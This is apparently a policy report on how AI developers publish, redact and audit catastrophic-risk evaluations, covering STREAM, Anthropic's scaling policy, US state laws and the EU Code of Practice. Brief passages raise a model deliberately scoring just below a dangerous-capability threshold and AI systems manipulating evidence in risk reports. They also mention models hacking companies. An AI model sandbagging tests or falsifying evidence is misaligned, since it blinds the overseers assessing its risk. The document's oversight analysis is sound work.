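| The interval reaches 40% | 86 | Met |
| The whole interval is above 40% | 116 | Not met |

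Under the third rule, a model could answer 115 questions correctly, or 46%, and outscore the experts without meeting the threshold. The second rule requires the developer to show that its model is safely below the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company adopted a similar principle in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that its models were far enough from each threshold. Under the current version, Anthropic just determines whether its models have met the threshold for automated research, so it could decide a doubtful case either way.

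Suppose the developer leaves out the interval. Readers see 37% against a threshold of 40% and may think the matter is settled. They can calculate the interval from the number of questions, but if that number is missing too, they can't tell whether the model is clearly below the threshold. With 2,500 questions, the interval would run from 35% to 39%, entirely below the threshold, but with 50 questions it would run from 24% to 50%, and the model could be above it.

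If the developer leaves out the experts' score instead, readers learn only that the model got 37% and the threshold is 40%. Many would take 37% for a failing grade, without realising that the model did nearly as well as PhD biologists on a test that almost everyone finds hard. The experts' score needs an interval as well. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval of about 52% to 72%. If the experts' 40% here were equally uncertain, their true average could plausibly be from 30% to 50%.

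Readers are least likely to notice a missing decision rule. They have a score, an interval, a comparison and a verdict, and may assume that the verdict follows from the numbers. They can't tell whether the developer chose its rule before or after it saw the score. Suppose the next model scores 41%, with an interval from 35% to 47%. A developer that had never stated a rule could say that this model hasn't met the threshold either, because the interval includes scores below it. Outsiders couldn't prove that the developer had switched from the first rule to the third.

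Readers also need to know how often the model refused to answer. If it refused 30 questions and the developer marked those as wrong, it got 93 right out of the 220 it attempted, or 42%. The refused questions may have been harder than the rest, but a reader who knew about the refusals would no longer be confident that the model was below the experts.

### From a danger to a decision

The invented case stops at the threshold, but a complete argument continues through the safeguards to the decision. It has eleven links:

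| Link | What must stay visible | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Harm considered | The kind of attacker or failure, and how the model could contribute | The particular pathogen, target or step |
| Threshold | The level of ability or risk, and what the developer does when a model reaches it | Usually nothing |
| Kind of test | Number and format of questions, scoring, who wrote them, and how closely they match the danger | The questions and answers |
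| Effort to draw out the model's ability | Version tested, safeguards switched on, refusals, tools, attempts and time spent | Prompts or jailbreaks that would help an attacker |
| Result | The score, its uncertainty, the number of runs and the best run | The model's dangerous answers |
| Comparison group | Number of people, their qualifications, time and resources, and their score with its uncertainty | Their names |
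| Rule for reading the result | Which results would have changed the verdict, and when the developer chose the rule | Usually nothing |
| Safeguards | Their kinds, how testers attacked them and how often they failed | Working ways around them |
| Remaining risk | The risk level after safeguards, and how much it depends on them | The specific weaknesses |
| Who decided | The office or body, and the evidence it had | Names of junior staff |
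| Who disagreed | The point in dispute, how serious it was and what the developer did about it | Names, and any dangerous detail in the objection |

Most of the dangerous material is about the tests and safeguards. Judgement calls are much safer to publish, because a weapon-maker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer read an interval generously or that two of its staff objected. So security is rarely a good reason to hide them. One exception is when a model might read the decision rule and deliberately score just below the threshold. A developer worried about this could give the exact threshold to an outside body before the test and publish it after retiring the questions.

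A report must give the reason for its rating of the remaining risk. Two models can have the same "low" rating, one because it can't help with a weapon and the other because filters stop it from helping. If a thief stole the weights, only the second would become much more dangerous.

Real results can be as unclear as the invented one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections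 in May 2025, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

A developer can admit that a step depends on judgement without revealing anything dangerous. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's then-current threshold for automating research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage risk report so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

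Outsiders can sometimes find a judgement call from the headings. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that there is a severe form of misalignment that appears in all contexts and that it doesn't know about. It supports this with four smaller claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Someone therefore judged that the four together justify a stronger conclusion than any of them alone. That can be correct if the four kinds of evidence are fairly independent, but not if the same mistake could undermine them all. Even without the redacted text, a reader can ask whether the evidence is independent.

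Readers also have reason to ask who benefited from a close judgement call. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that one of Anthropic's stated reasons for rewriting its policy was that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a declaration would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

### How STREAM covers the test

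The STREAM standard of August 2025, which covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, is the most useful guide for the links up to the decision rule. McCaslin and colleagues started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had made for judging reports on weapons tests. Three of them revised it separately and then combined their drafts. The group took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people use a late draft to grade two published reports, to see whether the graders reached similar results.

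The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- **Relevance to the threat** (3 criteria): what kind of attacker and ability the test concerns, which scores would be strong evidence either way, and an example question with an answer.
- **Test design and scoring** (9): the number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how the graders worked and how often they agreed.
- **Drawing out the model's ability** (3): the version tested, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and limits that testers used.
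- **The model's performance** (3): suitable averages or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison with people** (5): who took the test, how they scored and how much time and help they had. A developer without a human comparison explains why and offers another one.
- **Interpretation** (5): the conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements.

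Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For a comparison with human performance, for example, the developer earns half a point for giving the people's score, and the other half for adding its uncertainty, explaining the choice of statistic and noting any differences between the people's test and the model's. The information must be in the report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it fully satisfies every criterion. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues later scored came close to doing so.

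To make this easier, the standard includes a fill-in-the-blank template of about three pages. A developer fills in the first part once, describing the attackers it considered, the model versions it tested, its usual test methods and its overall conclusion. It fills in the second part for each test. The first part includes a sentence in which the developer must state what results would have led to a higher risk level, and whether it registered that rule before it got the results.

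McCaslin and colleagues give an example of such a rule. An imaginary developer tells the UK and US government testing institutes in advance that it will raise its model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. These include the model beating the experts' average on two or more benchmarks and raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. Agreeing on a rule like this beforehand would have settled how to read the 37%.

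A developer doesn't lose points for leaving out sensitive information if an independent party, such as a government institute, has received it and provides a statement about it. The statement is more useful if the party says what it checked. Confirming that the 250 questions exist is much weaker than confirming that they fairly test dangerous ability and that the answer key is right.

Sometimes a partial redaction is enough. One of the standard's examples includes a question about modifying a pathogen, but leaves out the pathogen's name and the property to be changed. Most of the sample answer is blanked out, with labels giving the number of missing steps and their approximate length in words. Readers also learn that the question is close to average difficulty for the test. They can see that the model had to write a long practical plan, which is much harder than recalling a fact, but the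 text contains no instructions an attacker could follow.

McCaslin and colleagues called their standard version 1 and expected to revise it. It was still the current version when Reed and colleagues used it in October 2025.

### What happens after the test

STREAM covers the later links only partly. It requires developers to state what safeguards their conclusion calls for, but it has no criterion for reporting the risk that remains once those safeguards are working, or who approved the release. A developer could therefore meet every criterion without telling readers who decided to sell a model with expert-level scores, or why. STREAM's advice on trials that measure uplift is also only preliminary.

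Anthropic's current policy covers more of this. For each threat, a risk report must give an assessment of the risk left after safeguards and state whether the model has crossed a threshold. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks and describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models make some of the risk unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. A reader who finds that argument in a report can therefore ask whether both bodies approved it.

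The policy is weaker on disagreement. Internal critics' comments on a draft go to the executives, the board and the Trust, but the company doesn't have to publish them. Readers only learned of the disagreement among senior staff about the August rating because Anthropic published Claude's review.

STREAM includes an example of how to report a dispute safely. Three of eight people on an imaginary safety team object to a "medium" risk rating. One thinks results from a trial with people justify a higher rating, another wants four to six more weeks of testing against skilled attackers, and the third expects the model to improve faster than forecast. An outside panel votes two to one for the rating, and the executives keep it but add monitoring. This account names nobody and gives no dangerous detail, but it shows readers which parts of the argument were weakest. In a small team, colleagues might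 still guess who objected, so a developer may sometimes need to describe the objections without saying how many people objected.

### When is a report "significantly redacted"?

Under Anthropic's test, a report is "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The missing information must be something "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in evaluating the overall risk.

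The reader in this definition is an expert, which makes the test stricter in some ways and more lenient in others. A safety researcher would notice a missing interval that a customer would overlook, but could also follow an argument despite gaps that would confuse most customers. In the invented case, the developer could probably cut all 250 questions from the report and still pass the test if it kept everything else. If it also cut the interval, the number of questions and the experts' score, a researcher could no longer tell whether the verdict was reasonable.

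The company's leaders, board and Trust apply the test, but they all receive the full report, so they have to imagine reading the public version without knowing what is missing. That is hard, and they may find the public version clearer than a stranger would. Anthropic notes that many employees also see the full text and can raise concerns. Like METR's four criteria, the test applies only to redactions, so it would not identify weaknesses in a thin section such as the one based on a survey of 16 staff.

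Anthropic has to arrange an outside review of a report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The company says it is moving slowly because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and it calls its approach "an experiment". Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help such organisations develop by committing to work with them.

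The policy also suggests why Anthropic chose this threshold. Once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk report, and they might also be good at deception. Anthropic recommends that developers then consider whether the models have manipulated key evidence, and an outside check would be especially valuable. The other condition makes some sense too, because any expert can criticise a fully public report. But those experts couldn't question Anthropic's staff, and METR found some of the most important problems in its reviews by doing so.

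Requiring both conditions works badly for biology. Suppose a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers. The model's risk report would probably need heavy redactions, so the public would depend more than usual on an outside reader. But Anthropic would not have to arrange a review unless the Trust asked for one, and that review could be private or cover only part of the report.

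Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable, a standard Williams and Freund call "a very high bar". If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold brings unwelcome scrutiny, the company again has some incentive not to declare it. In his article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the central principle of version 3.0 was trust, because Anthropic could change the policy's contents at any time.

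A reader could easily think the commitment is broader than it is. In a table near the start of the policy, Anthropic lists outside review of its risk reports among its plans for models that can automate research, without mentioning redactions. According to a footnote, the column containing these plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule applies.

If a review goes ahead, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and where they disagree. They also judge whether the redactions are material, but under the policy a redaction is material only if it matters to one of the reviewer's disagreements with the report. A reviewer who accepted a conclusion because of redacted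 evidence would have no material redactions to list, although that evidence would be material to everyone else. METR took a broader view in 2025, when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but still called a few redactions material.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models did not yet require an outside review, and in August it said that none had crossed the threshold for automating research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from November that the company had activated part of its policy. If a model has now crossed that threshold, outside review is compulsory for any significantly redacted report that covers it.

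### Can a complete report make weak evidence look strong?

A developer could supply all eleven links and still have poor evidence. Intervals, expert comparisons and rules registered in advance all look scientific, so readers might trust a bad test more because the developer reported it well. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can meet their standard even if its tests or risk assessments are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders have enough information to discover this. They warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions data as a warning of what companies may do to support a safety claim.

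An interval is especially easy to misread because it covers only some kinds of error. The one in the invented case covers luck in the choice of questions, but not mistakes in the answer key. If one answer in ten were wrong, the score could be off by as much as 10 points, more than the 6 points on either side of the interval. It also doesn't cover the possibility that the model hides its ability, or that the questions have little to do with making a weapon.

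This is a good reason not to treat completeness as proof of quality, but it doesn't justify publishing less. If a developer describes a weak test in detail, experts can find the fault. METR could make precise criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey because it had read the questions. A conclusion can also be correct even if the method behind it is weak. In October 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

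Customers and officials are less likely to find such faults themselves, so a developer should tell them how much each piece of evidence contributed to its conclusion, as STREAM asks. In one of STREAM's examples, an imaginary developer calls a trial with novices its primary evidence and a multiple-choice benchmark supporting evidence, because exam-style questions may not reflect practical skill. The developer also lists as "important" some internal tests that it considers too dangerous to describe. Readers can't assess those tests, but they know that the conclusion depends partly on them and that an outside reviewer should look at them first.

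## What does the law require when a developer redacts?

California's legal rules on redaction have applied since January 2026, New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar act. In all three states, a developer can keep the full text from almost everyone outside the company if it tells readers roughly what it cut and why. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice instead send an almost complete report to a regulator, but they only have to give the public a summary and don't have to mark what they removed.

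### The clause that three states share

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, repeat this clause almost word for word.

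The states allow redactions only for the reasons on their list, while the list in Anthropic's policy is not exhaustive. The states' list doesn't include contracts, so a promise of confidentiality to a data supplier would not obviously justify a redaction. It doesn't include personal privacy either, so privacy counts only where some other law protects it.

"Character" presumably means the kind of information removed. In the invented laboratory troubleshooting test, the developer would have to tell readers that it had cut the name of a laboratory step for public safety. It would not have to say how long the cut was, whether the cut was material, who had read the full text or when it would reconsider the cut. The laws also don't specify whether each cut needs its own description or one notice could cover them all.

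The clause applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with these laws, including its safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. In the transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Developers can put these summaries in a system card, so they may have to explain cuts there that Anthropic's policy would allow to go unmarked. A voluntary risk report probably falls outside the clause unless the developer uses it to supply a required summary. All three laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they exclude even a highly capable model trained with fewer.

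A developer can often avoid the redaction rules by writing less, because the laws require only summaries of risk assessments. A developer that publishes a long assessment and blacks out ten lines has to justify the redactions, but one that publishes a one-page summary without that material has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission. New York's law is slightly stricter about frameworks, which must describe the developer's practices "in detail", but it also requires only summaries of the assessments.

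Unmarked omissions may break a different rule. All three states prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, and the ban isn't limited to required documents. If a developer deletes a bad result without saying so, the remaining text could be misleading. However, the ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception might apply to Anthropic's failure to mention the contractor platforms in February, since the company says it had not considered them. But a court might ask whether overlooking them was reasonable.

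### Who could challenge a redaction in California?

Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller developers of covered models must also describe their redactions, but they face no penalty under the Act if they don't.

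The attorney general could challenge a redaction by arguing in court that it was not "necessary" and that the developer had therefore failed to publish a compliant document. But SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general a right to read the full text beforehand. Under the five-year rule, the text should still exist if investigators or a court obtain it by other means, but the attorney general would first need some reason to suspect a problem. Even if the claim succeeded, readers might not see the redacted text, because the penalty section provides only for money and doesn't mention an order to publish.

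An employee might supply the reason for suspicion. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. A safety researcher who saw a developer cite security to redact a merely embarrassing result could therefore report it. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none of its own.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism as it applies to redactions.

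Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more positive about the law as a whole. Their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies can check their claims. The report calls the law "a critical first step", but finds that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the amount of detail in safety frameworks as something California has yet to decide. If developers are mainly leaving things out of summaries, requiring more detail would help readers more than a stricter redaction rule.

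*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, lists amendments that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The amendments dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made assessments of models used inside a company confidential. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further.

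### Incident reports that the public can't request

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and large developers must send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. SB 53 exempts both kinds of document, along with whistleblower reports, from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them. The California Legislature explained in the Act that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident".

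That is a good reason for secrecy during an emergency, but the exemption has no end date. Instead, the Office will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and both states have similar exemptions from their records laws. Their deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, at 72 hours.

Even these totals will omit many serious events. Under all three laws, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury or meets another part of the definition. In August, members of Congress asked Anthropic about cases in which its models hacked unsuspecting companies. Those cases probably would not have counted, since nothing public suggests that they caused injuries or catastrophic damage.

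### What New York removed

An earlier version of New York's law, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, would have let the attorney general read a developer's full safety protocol on request, including the redacted text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes similar access for the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, as well as annual independent audits.

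Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's law. It dropped the audits and removed officials' right to see the full protocol. The version that takes effect in January contains the California-style redaction clause, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows.

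New York's law is still somewhat stronger than California's. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for a repeat violation, though only the attorney general can seek it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, and may consider requiring developers to publish more or to send it their frameworks. It might be able to use this power to ask for unredacted copies, but the Act doesn't say so. It probably couldn't stop developers by rule from redacting trade secrets, because the Act gives them that right.

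The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced on 15 May, would restore some of what the amendment removed. It would require large developers to hire an outside verifier each year. The verifier would read the unredacted documents and judge whether every redaction complied with the law, and officials could inspect the verifier's full report on request.

### Do the Illinois audits cover redactions?

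From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with section 10 of the Act, which includes the redaction clause. The auditor can see the unredacted version of everything the developer published under the Act. An auditor could therefore compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's pilot report, and find that information withheld as a trade secret was merely embarrassing. However, the Act doesn't mention redactions in its list of what an audit report must contain.

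The public might not learn much from that finding. The auditor has to describe "material" departures from the law and say whether the developer has "substantially complied", and might consider one bad redaction too minor to mention. The developer then publishes a summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". The developer could redact part of the auditor's criticism if it believed the passage revealed the same trade secret.

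If the Illinois Emergency Management Agency or the attorney general asks for access to the audit report, the developer may make the same redactions that the law permits in public documents. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records law. Lawmakers therefore seem to have expected that officials might sometimes have one, but the audit rules don't require developers to provide it.

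The penalties are the same as in New York, and a developer can also be penalized for failing to have an audit. The duty to publish a framework begins on the same day as the audits, so the first audit reports will probably cover a developer's earliest attempts to comply.

### What the EU regulator sees

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Developers can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in another way. The code's safety and security chapter concerns "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". The chapter's chairs assumed when drafting it that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

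Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office unredacted access to its safety framework within five business days of approving it. The signatory also sends a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. It can redact the report only where national security laws require it, not to protect trade secrets. In some cases it can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must first provide an interim version that justifies the release.

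The Model Report contains most of the eleven links in a safety argument. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgement and how it decided to proceed. It must give all relevant test results, explain how it scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities, and compare the scores with people's where it can. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards. The list doesn't include disagreement among staff, so a regulator would have to ask about it.

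For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. Random samples make it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples. The developer must also include any other record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, so a rare but alarming failure should be reported even if the random samples miss it.

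A signatory to the Code must update its Model Report if something materially undermines its case for the model's safety. A company that discovered unfiltered traffic like that on Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have to tell the AI Office, even if nobody had misused it. The Code also treats the theft of model weights as a serious incident, even if nobody is injured, and requires a first report within five days. Developers may redact incident reports only as far as other EU law requires.

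The Code requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards if published, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a phrase that the chapter's glossary doesn't define and that may cover more than trade secrets. A Model Report's summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the signatory doesn't have to mark or explain what it removes. For some models that are no riskier than one already assessed, the Code doesn't require a summary.

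European readers therefore depend heavily on the AI Office. It could notice that a public summary sounded more reassuring than the full report, but the Code gives it no specific procedure for objecting. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, including requests for information, access to models and recalls. How well it uses these powers will depend partly on staffing, and the chapter's chairs wanted the AI Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

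| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removing text from public documents | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation owed to readers | Character and justification, as far as secrecy allows | Same as California | Same as California | None |
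| Who may see the full text | The law names no outsider | The law names no outsider | An independent auditor, from 2028 | The AI Office, apart from national security redactions |
| Who can contest a redaction | The attorney general, by suing for a penalty | The attorney general, by suing for a penalty | The attorney general, by suing for a penalty; an auditor can criticise it | The AI Office, with no set procedure |
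| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | Not set by the Code |

### Hattingh's two proposals

In September 2025, when the state laws were still bills, Hattingh suggested two changes to how they treated trade secrets. The more important was a public-interest exception, which would prevent a developer from using trade secrecy to redact anything the public needed to be "reasonably" informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer managed them. The developer could still redact the same passage for security. The second change was for lawmakers to settle some cases in advance, for example by exempting model weights or by requiring enough description of a safety test for readers to judge whether it was adequate.

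His other proposal was a procedure for challenging redactions. The developer would submit its redactions and its reasons for them to the attorney general, who would evaluate them. If the state objected, the company could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform readers, and would then release an updated document. Hattingh left open whether the state should review every redaction and whether an independent body should do the reviewing. He pointed out that federal law already requires companies to justify some secrecy claims about hazardous chemicals and lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

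None of the three final laws contains either proposal, so a developer can redact a genuine trade secret even when readers can't judge the risk without it. Hattingh's exception might have required Anthropic to give readers of its pilot report a rough figure for the growth in effective compute, which METR considered material. The current state laws would let Anthropic withhold even a rough figure if it was a trade secret.

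Some of the safeguards that Hattingh considered weak have become weaker. Every bill he examined except California's let the attorney general request the unredacted protocol, but neither the RAISE Act nor the final Illinois law includes that right. None of the three laws sets a standard for an adequate explanation, a gap he had criticized in the bills. The final Illinois law kept the audits, though he doubted that auditors hired by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a difficult trade secret claim.

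Each law lets developers redact trade secrets, with no exceptions, so his warning that unqualified protection could strengthen companies' later claims to secrecy still applies.

### The developers' reply

Developers can object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. A state office that collected several companies' unredacted reports would be an attractive target for spies, and might protect the reports less well than the companies do. This is a serious objection to sending the attorney general every redacted passage, but officials could read the text on the company's premises instead. Illinois already lets developers require this of auditors and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The EU's Code allows the AI Office to specify a secure channel.

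The objection is weaker against a public-interest exception, because a developer could still redact on security grounds. It could withhold a weapon recipe or a working jailbreak, however much the public wanted to see it. The exception would only stop a developer from citing competition as its sole reason for hiding a fact that readers needed.

Developers could also argue that a vague exception is risky because, once a company had published a valuable training method, its competitors would still have it even if a court later decided that readers had not needed it. A workable procedure would therefore have to let the company keep the text private until the dispute was over. Hattingh's version gives the company a hearing and a chance to offer a less specific statement, but his outline doesn't cover appeals.

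Hattingh's answer to the concern about paperwork is that developers would still make the initial decision and could word their reports to protect their secrets. The exception would affect a developer's own decision only if the developer concluded that readers needed the secret, that no other wording would meet that need, and that there was no other ground for redaction. Reviewing every redaction would take more work, especially for a company that releases models often. But SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, and because the three states' laws share wording, one set of explanations could probably satisfy all of them.

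## Can auditors and government testers stand in for the public?

Developers have good reasons to keep some material out of public reports, so someone else has to read it on the public's behalf, perhaps an auditor, a government tester, an employee or a member of Congress. Each can check things that outsiders can't, but a public document reaches people with questions that none of these readers thought to ask.

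### The case for auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors inspect the companies that build the most capable models. An auditor would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Several contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

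They argue that transparency alone can't tell people how far to trust a developer. Many important details should stay confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. A company that chooses what to publish can also soften bad results or leave them out. The problem will probably get worse, because developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally and publish less about safeguards that criminals are trying to defeat.

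The proposal covers whole companies because an accurate audit of one product can still give a wrong picture of the company that makes it. In late 2025, for example, an auditor who tested only the public version of Claude could have found the biological filters working well, while contractors on Anthropic's contractor platforms were using models without them.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

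| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some safeguards on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; hidden training runs | About $1 million or more |
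| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model; training data; continuous monitoring; any decision or process | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

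Auditors can already work at level 1, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first examples. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 no earlier than 2027. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers.

At both levels, an auditor is much better at catching mistakes than lies. At level 1 the auditor mostly accepts what the company says, and at level 2 it still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. Current audits would therefore give only limited reassurance to a reader who suspects a developer of citing security to hide bad results.

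### What an auditor would publish

An audit report would give the auditor's conclusions, reasoning and reservations, along with the level of assurance. It would also list the risks the auditor examined and anything the audit didn't cover, including material the company refused to show. The board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version, so the audit would still leave the public with an incomplete account.

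In one sample conclusion for level 2, the auditors say they reproduced the company's tests of its model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A customer could learn from this that the company hadn't invented its scores. The customer would need the details of the tests, or a separate opinion, to judge whether the tests measured the right danger.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit conclusion to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. The customers in Grossman's example also draw an adverse conclusion when a seller leaves a box unlabelled, but an auditor has the advantage of knowing exactly what it asked to see.

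### Who pays, and who chooses?

If developers hire their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. A fee that doesn't depend on the result only partly solves this, because the auditor may still want to be hired again.

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors would find that limit hard to meet. A firm that worked only for six frontier developers, all paying the same, would get about 17% of its income from each. The firm could take on other work, or the profession could accept a higher limit. For level 3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay, and they called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to fund audits.

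A company that can choose its auditor can also look for a lenient one. Proposed remedies include standard contracts, accreditation, and an oversight body that could inspect audits and punish bad ones, like the US board that supervises the auditors of public companies. Lead auditors would be barred from directly owning shares in the company under audit. Other members of the team could own shares if they disclosed them, because so many of the experts own some.

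Anthropic has similar rules for the external reviewers of its risk reports. It chooses the reviewers in consultation with its board, but needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. A reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company, and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its success. These rules are sensible, but a developer that chooses its own reviewer can still avoid one it expects to be harsh.

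### How much is a secret opinion worth?

Suppose that 20 out of 100 safety claims are wrong. An auditor catches half of the wrong ones and never rejects a correct one, so it approves 90 claims, of which 10 are wrong. A reader who learns that the auditor approved a claim should lower their estimate of the chance that it is wrong from 20% to about 11%. If a second auditor independently caught half of the remaining errors, the chance would fall to about 6%. But if both auditors relied on the same company documents, they might miss the same errors, in which case the second audit would add little.

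Readers can't do this calculation without knowing how often the auditor misses errors, and a single opinion doesn't show that. An oversight body could estimate that rate by repeating some audits with full access, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough to allow this. Until then, readers have to judge an auditor by its access, its conflicts of interest and its record. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, which counts in METR's favour.

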